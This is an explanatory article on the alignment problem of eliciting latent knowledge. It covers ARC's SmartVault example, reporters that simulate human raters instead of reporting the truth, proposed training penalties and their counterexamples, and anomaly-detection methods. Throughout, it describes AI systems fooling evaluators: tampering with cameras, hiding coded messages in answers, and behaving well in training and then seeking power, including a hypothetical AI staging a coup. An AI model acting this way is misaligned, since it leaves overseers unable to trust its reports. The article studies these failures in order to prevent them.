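# Eliciting Latent Knowledge: getting an AI predictor to report what it knows

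## The problem as ARC stated it in December 2021, and why it matters

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including facts that its trainers cannot check. The knowledge is "latent" in that it is in the model's internal state and shapes its outputs without appearing in them. ELK is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu (2021) named the problem and gave it its standard form in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the first technical report of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit that Christiano founded. When ARC announced the report, it called the problem "central to alignment" and described the core difficulty as learning to map an AI's model of the world onto a human one.

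### The SmartVault

The running example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a single diamond with many sensors and actuators (locks, motors, traps). The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know which of the many possible combinations of actuator movements would stop a clever thief, so an AI chooses the movements.

The core of that AI is a trained model called the predictor. It uses what the camera has shown so far and a candidate sequence of actions to predict the video the camera would record if the vault carried out those actions. People watch some of the predicted videos and rate them, and another model learns to predict their ratings so that a person doesn't have to watch every video. A search procedure then evaluates many action sequences and executes the one whose predicted video scores best.

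The raters in this loop judge the camera image and never check the diamond itself. A plan that lets the thief take the diamond and leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal therefore earns the same rating as a plan that stops the thief. In the plain-language retelling in Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), the thief tapes a photo of the diamond over the camera lens. The AI may foresee the whole theft in detail, and the plan still earns a high rating because the raters see what looks like the diamond.

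Christiano and colleagues favour adding more cameras but do not want to depend on them. A person could inspect the vault, but in the worst case the system incapacitates the visitor and writes the visitor's report itself. The researchers also dislike the idea of a permanent arms race in which people keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

ARC's preferred remedy is to ask about the tampering directly. If the predictor correctly forecasts what a camera will show after someone has tampered with it, then information about the tampering must be somewhere in its computation. ARC therefore adds a reporter, a second output branch that shares this computation and answers plain-language questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People could reject a plan if the answer were "no", without understanding how the theft worked.

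The obvious first training method is to use episodes that people can judge with confidence. A weak AI operates the controls, so that any tampering is easy to spot. People write down the right answers, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match. The hope is that the reporter will stay truthful when a stronger AI makes plans that nobody can follow. This is plausible because the predictor has already worked out where the diamond is, and reading that off may well be the most natural way to answer.

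### Two reporters with the same score

To show how the method could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor works by inference in a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends directly on the first, and each variable has a rule giving its probabilities for each combination of values of the variables that point to it. Inference means working out how observing some variables changes the probabilities of others. For example, if "wire intact" points to "alarm rings" and the alarm stays silent during a break-in, the probability that the wire is intact drops.

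The predictor's net has variables for the actions and for the first and second parts of the video. Many other variables lie between them, from the voltage on a wire to the presence of the diamond. The predictor fixes the first part of the video and the actions, then computes probabilities for everything else, including the second part of the video. If it predicts that the camera will show a diamond because a robber will tamper with the camera, the intermediate variables must represent the tampering.

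People have a net too, with different variables. A person might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values like "in the vault", "in the robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. Two reporters can now answer the question about the pedestal:

- The direct translator goes to the predictor's own variables, finds the point where the diamond is, looks up which human description covers that point, and answers from that.
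- The human simulator takes only the video and the actions, works out what a person would believe after seeing them, and gives that as the answer.

Let the predictor's internal state be z, the predicted video v and the actions a. The translator's answer is a function T(z). The simulator's answer is a function H(v, a), defined as whatever a human rater would answer. Because the training labels are also the human raters' answers, the simulator matches every label, including the wrong ones. Assuming the predictor is accurate, the translator matches them all only if the raters made no mistakes.

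In an example with invented numbers, the reporter trains on 1,000 labelled episodes, all of which the raters judge correctly. In the 10 episodes that follow, a thief takes the diamond and leaves no trace that a person could find. A second version of the example is the same except that thefts fooled the raters in 10 of the 1,000 training episodes, so they wrote "the diamond is there" when it was not.

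| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Training, all 1,000 labels correct: answers matching the labels | 1,000 (0% error) | 1,000 (0% error) |
| Training, 10 of 1,000 labels wrong: answers matching the labels | 990 (1% error) | 1,000 (0% error) |
| 10 later undetectable thefts, in either case: answers matching the truth | 10 | 0 |

The two reporters tie if the labels are perfect, and incidental details of the training method then determine which one training produces. If ten labels are wrong, the simulator scores higher. The owner cares about the bottom row but can't compute it, because the raters would label all ten of those thefts "the diamond is there", and the translator would score zero against those labels.

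Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the same problem earlier, put more weight on the labelling errors. Christiano and colleagues set them aside and worked on the tie. They thought people could reduce errors to perhaps one in a billion by labelling only cases where they are confident, having an AI critic point out ways a label might be wrong, and rechecking the few labels with an unusually large effect on the result. That rate sounds optimistic for anything humans do by hand. They were still right to put the tie first, because it remains even when the labels are perfect. A training method that favoured the translator by a margin worth more than ten mismatches would also still select the translator despite the ten bad labels in the example. Such a method is hard to find. Richer training data does not reliably favour the translator, especially under an ontology mismatch, where the predictor's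 concepts do not line up with human ones in any simple way.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* acknowledges that no real predictor is a tidy Bayes net. It uses a worst-case standard, under which a training strategy fails if any plausible way for the predictor to work would defeat it. ARC applies this standard through a game in which a "builder" proposes a strategy and a "breaker" looks for a counterexample. Bayes nets are a plausible way to reason about at least some of the world some of the time, so a strategy that fails on them does not meet the standard. ARC also says it would be odd for a method to work on a messy predictor but fail on a clean one.

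### What a solution has to achieve

The formal statement covers any model trained by gradient descent (the standard procedure, which adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to reduce its loss, a measure of error), not only models that predict video. The baseline is the model a developer would have trained without considering ELK, specified by an architecture M, a loss function L and the trained parameters θ*. Christiano and colleagues call this the unaligned benchmark. A solution supplies a modified architecture M⁺, which has the same inputs and outputs but can also answer a question Q afterwards, and a way to train M⁺ with a similar amount of computation. The trained M⁺ must run in about the same time as the benchmark and have about the same loss when nobody asks a question. When someone asks Q, M⁺ must give an answer A that it does not unambiguously "know" to be worse than some other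 answer A′.

The cost conditions matter because if an honest vault cost ten times as much as a dishonest one, everyone would have a reason to build the dishonest one. The last condition is modest in that a model can meet it while being ignorant or honestly mistaken.

All the weight now rests on "know", and the three authors have no definition of it. They offer informal tests instead. Suppose the model answers A, the better answer was A′, and the question concerns some fact Z, say whether the diamond is in the room. The case that the model knew better is compelling if all of these hold:

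1. The question is plainly about Z, both here and in the relevant training examples.
2. A and A′ are very different answers.
3. Z has observable effects, and people roughly understand them.
4. The model understands how people use the words. It can predict what they would say about hypothetical cases, and it answers correctly wherever people can work out Z for themselves.
5. Z matters to the model's original task, so that different outputs would have been best had Z been different.
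6. Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks Z, and the model achieves a lower loss because it does.
7. On this very input, that same feature makes the model's outputs do much better in the real world, where A′ is right, than they would in a world where A was.

The undetectable theft passes all seven tests. The predictor forecasts a faked picture accurately because something inside it tracks the fake. These are tests for a convincing counterexample, not necessary conditions for knowledge, and nobody has a procedure for running them on an arbitrary network.

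### Whether language models have beliefs at all

Eliciting latent knowledge presupposes that the predictor knows things, which a philosopher may doubt. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out four criteria for calling an internal state of a large language model (LLM) a belief. The state should be accurate on questions where one would expect the model to be right, coherent, so that a sentence and its negation do not both come out true, and uniform, so that the same representation works for cities and for arithmetic. The model should also use the state to produce its output. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that tracking the truth may help a system predict well, so they reject the popular argument that a system trained only to predict the next word cannot know anything. But they allow that no state inside a language model might meet the four criteria,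 in which case talk of its beliefs would not be very useful.

Their discussion of accuracy reaches ARC's problem by starting from how to test for a belief. Such a test needs statements whose truth is settled, and on those statements many other properties coincide with truth, such as being true and easy to verify online, or true and believed by most Westerners. A reading that tracks one of these properties can't be distinguished from one that tracks truth until both are tried on statements where the property and truth differ.

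Later evidence suggests that there is something to elicit. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the four criteria using probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal activations. Large models did well on accuracy. Pushing the activations along the direction the probe had found reliably changed what the models did, which is evidence of use. Coherence was only moderate, and uniformity appeared when the probes were trained on diverse data. Herrmann and Levinstein had doubted that behaviour alone would reveal stable beliefs, but *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that the probabilities models state when asked are fairly good measurements of belief, especially for the most capable models. This is encouraging for everyday questions but settles little about ELK, because a human simulator would also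 do well on questions that people can answer.

Christiano and colleagues replied to worries of this kind that every strategy they examined failed even in cases where nobody would dispute that the model knows. The human simulator gets the diamond wrong no matter how simple the question is or how well the predictor understands the theft and the English language. They would count it as significant progress if research reached the point where people could seriously argue over whether the model really knew. This seems right as a way of organising research, but it does not fully answer the philosophers, because they stipulate that the Bayes-net predictor represents the theft, and whether a given real network does so is an empirical question.

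### Why plain questions might be enough

Christiano and colleagues restrict themselves to narrow ELK, which covers plain questions with unambiguous answers. Swapping the diamond for a fake in one quick move is clearly robbery, and the reporter must flag it. Replacing its carbon atoms one at a time over many years is a borderline case, and they accept any answer from the reporter. The reporter also doesn't have to teach anyone new concepts. It has to distinguish the ordinary explanation for a picture, such as people looking well because they are well, from others that would fit the same picture, such as the camera pointing at a screen or the people being actors or machines.

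ARC argues that correct answers in clear cases may be enough for safety, because securing a good future resembles guarding the diamond. If AI systems keep people safe and leave them room to become wiser, people can put off the hard questions about what they want. If it ever becomes unclear whether the humans in a predicted future are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong, so the AI need not be right about unclear cases. To judge long-term plans, ARC imagines a chain of delegation. A person today uses the reporter to check which possible version of themselves tomorrow is safe and trustworthy. That version picks the next delegate, and so on, until someone far along the chain is wise enough to evaluate the plan.

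ARC acknowledges a weak step in this argument. Suppose a brilliant marketer designs a ten-second advert that leaves its viewer devoted to paperclips five years later. Nothing a person could recognise as harm happens, so narrow ELK would not flag it. ARC tentatively proposes comparing the many futures that look equally good from today. In almost all of them the viewer does not care about paperclips, so ARC would discount the one in which the viewer does. ARC admits that this fix needs much more work.

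The larger plan addresses what alignment researchers call outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means finding a reward that would be safe for a very capable AI to maximise. Christiano and colleagues illustrate it with Cakey, an AI rewarded for how delicious people say its cakes are, on a scale of 1 to 10. Once it is capable enough, Cakey stages a coup and forces everyone to score its cakes 10 for ever. If ELK were solved, people could instead take the world model that makes such an AI effective, ask it whether people in each predicted future are alive and free to change their minds, among other plain questions, and reward plans based on the answers. The plan has other steps, all of them rough, but Christiano and colleagues think that solving ELK is much of the difficulty.

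Inner alignment means getting a model that really pursues the reward, rather than one that behaves well during training and seeks power once deployed. ARC promises less from a solution to ELK here, but the two problems are similar. Both require a training method that prefers an honest model to a different one with the same loss, so a method that could distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator might also work for inner alignment.

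### Two hopes, and an objection

It seemed to ARC's researchers that people who expect alignment to go well in practice rely on one of two hopes. Some hope ELK will turn out to be easy, either because reporters trained on simple questions will generalise honestly or because some other practical method will work. Others hope ELK will become hard only for superintelligent systems, and that weaker AIs, kept to tasks people can check piece by piece, will solve it (or alignment as a whole) before then. ARC's researchers had met nobody who thought the problem would be real and stay unsolved but not matter. Holding that view would mean trusting an AI-run factory without being able to find out whether it was making weapons.

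Either hope may come true, but ARC wanted a worst-case solution so that it would not have to rely on them. A method that works on human-level AI might fail soon after AI passes that level, with little warning and, if progress is fast, little time to find another. Researchers can also try and discard many strategies on paper in the time it takes to test one by experiment. Even if the search failed, experimenters would learn what to watch for.

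In a 2022 post on alignment plans, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that eliciting latent knowledge misses the hard part of alignment. He wrote that an AI's abilities may at some point jump far beyond its training, which he calls a "sharp left turn". The jump might not come from gradient descent, just as the rapid growth of humanity's technical knowledge came through culture rather than genes. A reporter trained alongside the AI would then lose track of the AI's concepts just when they became dangerous. If the reporter did keep up, it would itself be a powerful system, and someone would have to make sure it was honest too. Soares concluded that the plan leaves out the hard problem because it assumes that abilities grow slowly through gradient descent.

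Part of this objection restates ELK. A worst-case solution has to cope with concepts that are alien to people, so saying that the concepts may become alien amounts to predicting that nobody will find such a solution. The point about where abilities come from is more serious. Christiano and colleagues had considered a version of it, in which the predictor trains new models as it runs and knowledge builds up inside them. They sketched a few ways of applying ELK again to these inner models, but conceded that they had very little idea how hard this would be. Soares does not give an example of a computation that a reporter could follow before the jump but not after it. Without one, ARC's builder has nothing to work on, which makes the objection less useful but is not evidence that the jump will not happen.

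ARC was hopeful in December 2021. It had first thought the core of the problem was finding any training objective that prefers the translator to the simulator. By the time it published, several of its ideas seemed to handle the simplest version of that problem, and it was no longer sure that a fundamental difficulty existed. By the end of 2022, it expected to have the beginnings of a solution, or at least a good understanding of what makes the problem difficult. The three authors differed on the odds. Christiano put perhaps 50% on a worst-case solution being possible, and 25% on major progress within a year that would change the picture.

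## Training strategies proposed since 2021, and why none is guaranteed to work

Training a reporter on easy questions was the opening round of ARC's builder-breaker game, and the human simulator defeated it. Christiano and colleagues play each round in the same way:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a test case, which is a way the predictor and the people labelling its data might think.
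3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
5. The builder may demand more detail, or argue that the case is impossible.

If the builder's objection fails, the strategy is rejected and the builder must propose another. The breaker doesn't have to show that the case is likely, so a rejected strategy might still work on every model anyone builds.

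### Better labels

The builder next proposes getting labels from someone who knows more than the raters. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then writes down what actually happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates the observer would then contradict the operator's label, while the direct translator would match it.

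The breaker answers with a reporter that uses only human concepts but reasons with them better than any observer. It checks all 100 flaws and finds number 9. In training it is wrong only when the trick also fools the predictor, and then the translator is wrong too, so the two again score equally. They give different answers when the AI corrupts the camera's memory through a quirk of transistors that no person knows about, because even perfect reasoning with human concepts misses that attack.

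If people know too little, AI assistants could teach them more. Researchers have proposed several ways to train trustworthy assistants, such as debate and iterated amplification, which break a hard task into pieces small enough for a person to check. Christiano and colleagues grant the builder that these methods work and that the assistants are honest. The breaker replies that gradient descent can acquire knowledge in any form that lowers the loss, whereas the assistants must find it in a form people can follow, which may take far more compute. For example, a stronger successor to AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, might take much less compute to train than a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Since a solution to ELK is allowed only slightly more compute than the ordinary predictor, the assistants could reach that limit before people understand the attack.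 The builder would win this round by proving that assisted people can learn whatever gradient descent learns with a similar amount of compute, but ARC saw no way to do that.

The builder can instead use the search that trains models to improve human understanding directly. Imitative generalization, a proposed method, searches over possible changes to the human Bayes net for the one that lets people predict best, penalizing changes they find improbable. People then adopt the new net and use it to label episodes. ARC considered this even more speculative than the assistants, but again assumed that it works. It still fails if the best net for prediction has no variable for "diamond" or "robber". Someone who adopted that net would predict the video very well but not know how to answer a question about the pedestal. Worse, the net might keep a variable called "diamond" whose meaning had changed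 without anyone noticing.

### When the concepts do not line up

The obstacle in that last round is ontology mismatch, where the AI's concepts differ from ours. In the usual example, people think about solid objects and fluids, while the AI represents only atoms and empty space. "The diamond" then corresponds to a huge family of arrangements of atoms, and the translator needs a rule for recognising them. The AI's concepts could also be coarser than ours. It might predict how a society will change from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes.

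Christiano and colleagues thought a deep mismatch between the predictor's physics and ours was unlikely. They worried far more about "messy" mismatches, where the predictor's internal quantities are neither finer nor coarser versions of human concepts, and people might not recognise them as concepts at all. The predictor might mix rules of thumb about how to think with beliefs about the world, or reason from many correlations that capture real regularities but have no hierarchy. As evidence, they noted in 2021 that researchers who looked inside large language models could recognise some of the structure but could not understand much of the rest.

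Translation may still be possible when a model's concepts don't match ours. Suppose aliens who simulate our universe gave us the code and a computer to run it on. Working out the simulation's rules from scratch might take tens of thousands of years, but if people could watch the program draw them walking about as it ran, the match between code and everyday objects might become obvious within a few years. A training method based on this hope would have to specify how people would recognise the right match for any given model, which is the original problem. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center's call for entries to a contest in early 2022, therefore advised entrants that better data alone would probably not be enough and that the training loss should depend on the model's internal structure.

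### Penalties on the reporter

The way to do that is with a regularizer, a penalty R that depends on how the reporter works:

total loss = error on the labelled questions + λR

λ sets the weight of the penalty R. If the labels contain no errors, the first term is the same for both reporters, so training should favour the one with the smaller R. The builder needs a penalty that is smaller for the translator in every plausible case.

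Penalizing complexity may not favor the translator over the simulator. The translator needs only a rule for each concept, while the simulator must contain a whole model of how people think. But the human model has a fixed size, and the translation rules can grow without any obvious limit as the predictor becomes larger and stranger. Christiano and colleagues give an example in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by three fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and explain the counts by objects with simple behavior, such as one that moves diagonally at a steady speed. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells behind each object, so its length grows in proportion to the patterns. The simulator stores the objects' behavior, which takes up relatively less space as the patterns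 grow, so with large enough patterns it is the simpler program.

The builder could also penalise a reporter for working with many different predictors. A translator is specific to one predictor: it might decide whether the diamond is in the room by testing whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would produce gibberish on another predictor. By contrast, the simulator works with any predictor that represents the video and actions in the same way. The breaker's reporter avoids the penalty by spot-checking the predictor first and outputting nonsense if anything looks unfamiliar, so it works with exactly one predictor. It needs little information to memorise what that predictor looks like if the predictor is simple to describe, as a simulation with a few physical laws and a vast number of atoms would be. The counterexample may fail because a good predictor must also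 contain the starting state of the room and the people in it, which takes a long description. ARC doubted that this would save the penalty but considered the question open.

Penalising computation time looks more promising. The simulator has to reason through the human model to answer even one question, while the translator can reuse reasoning the predictor has already done. Translation may itself be slow when there are 10¹³ variables to consult, but the amount of reasoning the translator can reuse may also grow with the predictor. The breaker can defeat this penalty only by assuming that the training questions never require very hard reasoning in human terms. Hard cases exist, such as encrypted messages, but many of them would also be too hard for the predictor and so give the translator no advantage. Christiano and colleagues wrote that this counterexample "offers much more hope" than the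 earlier ones, because someone might still find a dataset on which honest translation is decisively faster.

A refinement penalizes the reporter for the predictor's computation too, so that the penalty is larger for reading variables the predictor computes late. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and hides the theft behind a fake screen that later rips. Asked whether the diamond is safe, the translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the screen will rip, since that determines what people will believe. The breaker's counterexample reverses this order. A very competent robber first rigs the camera so that nobody will ever notice anything, and then decides whether to steal. The predictor can now compute what people will believe before it computes whether the diamond will be gone. A dishonest reporter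 can therefore be faster than the translator by saying "the diamond is safe" as soon as it can show either that this is true or that people will believe it.

The last of these penalties is for inconsistency across inputs. Suppose that a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops them, and that some harmless-looking action, such as repeatedly reading one location in memory, often leads to tampering. In Christiano and colleagues' example, the predictor knows that after this action there is a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the vault stops the robber, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People don't know that the action matters and give each explanation a 1% chance. When the simulator sees a safe-looking diamond, it therefore treats the two explanations as equally likely. Over many runs, it reports tampering 25% of the time and a successful defence 25% of the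 time, but almost never both, whereas independent events with those frequencies would coincide about 6% of the time. The translator reports 49% and 1%, with no odd pattern between them, so a penalty on such patterns would favour it.

The bad reporter can pass the checks by adjusting its stories. ARC suspected that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise the checks would be enough to establish the truth. Cheating also has to take little compute. The reporter must find out where people's expectations are wrong, which seems to require running the huge predictor repeatedly, but a model only twice the size of the human one might reveal enough errors with a tiny fraction of the compute. ARC rightly called this argument "very far from watertight", since it needs both a successful way to cheat and a convenient intermediate model.

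These counterexamples matter less in practice than they do in the game. If someone handed it a powerful AI with little time to prepare, ARC would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering. This requires only that at least one reporter reports each case of tampering. ARC thought this could plausibly work for ordinary cases of mismatched concepts, but expected it to fail for large models that themselves train or search through further models as they run.

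### The 2022 contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered outsiders prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for ELK training strategies. To win, entrants had to propose a strategy that would survive a situation combining all the known difficulties, or show that some of those difficulties could not occur together. The strategy did not have to solve ELK, but defeating it had to require a new counterexample. *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. ARC accepted none of the proposals as a solution. It had a counterexample to each of the main groups of winning proposals, and most entries explored approaches it had already considered.

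Training could require the reporter to be continuous, by penalising it when its answers change sharply but the predictor's internal state has hardly changed. The final results credit this idea to Sam Marks, who won $20,000, the largest award in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Suppose a series of robbers each put up a fake screen in front of the camera, the first in one second, the next in half a second, and so on, until the tenth does it between two frames. The ninth and tenth robberies are almost identical, so the translator gives nearly the same answers about both, while the simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe". The penalty fails if the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences. Inserting "not" into a sentence barely changes the predictor's state but greatly changes the world it describes, so an honest translator's answers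 would also have to change sharply.

The most popular prizewinning idea was to reward a reporter for being useful to another AI, for instance by helping it guess the predictor's internal state. Honest answers carry a lot of information about that state, but dishonest answers can too, through a code hidden in their phrasing. Entrants blocked this by allowing only a few possible answers and requiring them to be consistent. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) replied that the reporter could still hide its message in answers about facts that nobody can check against the video, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Leaving out irrelevant questions removes that example, but whenever tampering is possible, there are also many relevant facts that nobody can check. ARC granted that this counterexample required an extra pessimistic assumption about the world, which is why these proposals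 won prizes.

Another winning approach trains a series of reporters alongside gradually stronger predictors. Many machine learning researchers hope that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest, because each step needs only a small update. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second, quite different way of forecasting and gradually gives it more weight. The predictor changes smoothly, but the reporter needs a whole new set of rules as soon as the new method appears, and adding a human simulator for that part may be simpler than learning to translate it. The reporter would then be honest about some of what the predictor knows and simulate people for the rest. Of all the contest ideas, this one seems closest to how people actually train models, and experiments could investigate whether real predictors switch methods like this.

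The other prize-winning families ran into related trouble:

| Proposal | Why it might favour the translator | ARC's counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise reading many parts of the predictor's state | The translator may need only a few variables near the fact in question | Fewer variables may settle what people will believe than settle the truth |
| Compress the state so that it answers questions but no longer reveals the video | The simulator needs the video | The compressor can simulate people itself and store their beliefs |
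| Edit the state to change one answer, rerun the predictor, and check that the other answers change sensibly | The translator reads the variables that cause later events | A reporter can treat a small edit as a coded instruction about which story to tell |

### A theorem about feedback

ARC's game shows that particular strategies can fail. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result about training by feedback. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with added nodes for an agent's decisions and the score it receives. One diagram describes the real environment, and another describes the agent's beliefs about it. The agent observes some variables, is asked about a variable Y and gives an answer D.

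The answer D is truthful if it is the actual value of Y, and honest if it is the value the agent considers most probable given what it has observed. A football referee who trusts linesmen with a 99% success rate, and repeats a call that happens to be wrong, is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that truthfulness and honesty coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations are enough to settle the question. Developers could then reward honesty by rewarding true answers, if they always knew which answers were true.

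Developers can reward an agent only for agreeing with an evaluator. In the paper's example, an agent learns to judge whether pieces of code are correct. It scores 1 if its answer matches a human engineer's verdict and 0 otherwise. An agent that always gives the evaluator's verdict is an "evaluation simulator", which generalizes the human simulator to any kind of evaluator.

Theorem 5.1 covers an evaluator who makes learnable mistakes, meaning that in some training situation the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. With such an evaluator, every robustly capable agent (one that achieves the best possible score) is an evaluation simulator. This is because, where the two guesses differ, the agent scores higher by answering with its guess about the verdict, so an optimal agent gives that answer while believing something else.

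Occasional errors are not enough to trigger this. For example, if the engineer overlooked a certain kind of bug in 30% of the programs that have it, and nothing in the code indicated which ones, the best guess about the label would still be "incorrect", so the honest answer would still be optimal. If the engineer overlooked it in 70% of them, the best guess would be "correct", and an optimal agent would give that answer even though it could see the bug. The formal proof also covers only situations that occur in training. An agent could learn such bugs as exceptions, copy the engineer's errors on them, and be honest about everything else.

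Theorem 5.2 assumes that the engineer labels every training example correctly but would be fooled by some code outside the training data, such as programs with deliberately hidden flaws. Two goals then get a perfect score in training: giving the most probable true answer and giving the answer the engineer would give. An agent that always aims to give the engineer's answer is optimal in training but wrong about the hidden flaws. A training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce this one.

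This result restates ARC's tie between two reporters using exact definitions, which make its limits easier to see. It depends mainly on indifference. Friedl and colleagues define a strategy as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. Once both agents are shown to be optimal in training, the conclusion follows almost immediately. "May" has no probability attached, and the theorem rules out only certainty, which even a strategy that produced an honest agent 999 times in 1,000 would not provide. A penalty on internal computation can avoid the theorem by favouring one of the agents. Ordinary gradient descent might avoid it too, if it leans towards honest answers and someone can establish that it does.

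The theorem also assumes that the agent and the developers share the same variables, which sets ontology mismatch aside. The tie therefore arises even when an engineer and an agent mean exactly the same thing by "correct". But with shared concepts the translator can be very short, and ARC's counterexample to penalising complexity needs a long one. Neither the theorem nor that counterexample rules out a complexity penalty for a predictor whose concepts are much like people's. The main danger for such a penalty is that a predictor with a good model of the world already contains a model of people, which the simulator could reuse instead of building its own.

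## ARC's later approach: explaining the predictor instead of training a reporter

During 2022 ARC stopped looking for a better penalty on reporters. By the end of the year it was working almost entirely on its favourite idea from the 2021 report, which was to examine why a predictor's forecasts are consistent. ARC's late-2022 post *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the new plan, called mechanistic anomaly detection, which doesn't involve training a reporter. Researchers find the normal reason why the predicted video shows a diamond in cases they trust, then check whether that reason also explains a new prediction.

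### The normal reason for a diamond on camera

Suppose the owner of the vault has a set of trusted episodes in which the diamond appears to stay put and really does. The predictor's forecasts for these episodes share a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels form the image of a diamond, the views from several cameras agree, and the image hardly changes from one moment to the next. ARC wants to explain this pattern starting from the predictor's weights and inputs, rather than by saying that training fitted the predictor to reality. If the predictor simulates physics, the explanation might be that the diamond's atoms form a stable arrangement, so the light they reflect into the cameras stays the same.

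Suppose the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond for a new plan, but under that plan a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The picture stays steady only because the robber built a fake that reflects light the same way. The normal reason doesn't apply, so the owner rejects the plan. The normal reason also doesn't apply if the robber feeds the cameras a false picture, because light from the diamond no longer determines what they show. ARC argues that it doesn't apply even to a replica that matches the diamond atom for atom. An undisturbed diamond keeps its shape because small jolts can't dislodge its atoms, whereas here a huge disturbance happened to leave the same arrangement behind.

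This check doesn't require anyone to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones, and there is no human simulator for training to select. People only have to choose the trusted episodes. Because the check looks for unusual processing rather than unusual inputs, it can pass a strange-looking episode and flag an ordinary-looking one. ARC hoped it would also catch an AI that behaves well in training and turns on its developers later.

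Real predictors would have many reasons for forecasting a safe diamond, and some tampering might slip into the trusted episodes. In an example with invented numbers, the diamond looks safe in 90% of the episodes because nobody tried to steal it, in 9.5% because the locks held, and in 0.5% because of tampering. The owner doesn't know which reasons are bad but is confident that the bad ones cover at most 1% of episodes. ARC's rule considers every set of reasons that covers at least 99%. Here, the only such sets are all three reasons together and the first two without tampering. A new plan passes if every such set explains why its diamond looks safe. A plan that relies on tampering therefore fails, because the second set can't explain it, while a plan that relies on the locks passes.

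Honest reasons that cover less than 1% of episodes also fail the check. ARC considered this manageable but saw new situations as a more severe problem. If no trusted episode includes a robber, a clever defence against one is as unfamiliar as tampering, so the check may flag both.

ARC's suggested remedy uses a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. After a successful defence, the camera and the plate agree because both detect that the diamond is still there. If a robber fakes both readings, they agree only because the robber arranged it. Under the proposed check, each reading could have a new reason, but the two would have to agree for the normal reason. A clever defence would pass, because it keeps the diamond in place and the normal explanation accounts for everything after that. ARC put this idea aside until it had a precise notion of explanation.

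### Three tasks

Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the plan into three tasks:

1. Define what counts as an explanation, by formalising what ARC calls heuristic arguments or heuristic explanations.
2. Find explanations of a trained model's behaviour that are specific enough to separate a real diamond from a faked picture.
3. Check whether a particular case happens because of a given explanation.

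ARC expected significant progress on the definition and the checking within six months. It had no simple argument that finding explanations was feasible, and it named finding them as the main technical risk. It hoped that a computer could search for the explanation while training searches for the model. If the explanation needs no more parameters than the model, finding the explanation should take no longer than finding the model.

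An explanation can be larger than the model it explains. In the Game of Life, about 200 bits describe the rules, but a regularity might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC answered that a pattern has to arise often in the model's own simulation to cause a regularity, so a search with the same amount of computation should find it too. People would not need to understand the explanation, which makes ARC's goal more modest than that of researchers who want readable accounts of a network. ARC argued that if even this search is infeasible, those researchers will probably run into serious difficulty too.

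For the definition, ARC drew on a way mathematicians make estimates. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from the default that, if nothing is known about how two events are related, the probability of both is estimated by multiplying their separate probabilities. For example, a number near 10,000 is prime with probability of about 1/ln(10,000), or 10.9%. Treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent gives 0.109 × 0.109, or about 1.2%, so there should be roughly one such pair between 10,000 and 10,100. There are four, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. That is a high count, but the estimate allows for chance variation.

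An estimate can also be wrong because someone overlooked a connection. The same calculation predicts about one pair of primes (x, x + 1) in that range, but there are none, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. For pairs (x, x + 2), accounting for even and odd numbers raises the estimate. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together with the other known corrections, this raises the estimate for large numbers by about 30%.

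ARC wants to automate this with a heuristic estimator, a program that estimates a quantity from a set of arguments about it. New arguments can change the estimate, whereas an incomplete proof doesn't change a proof checker's output. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties such a program should have, including that irrelevant arguments don't change the estimate. They knew of no program with all six.

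### Telling mechanisms apart

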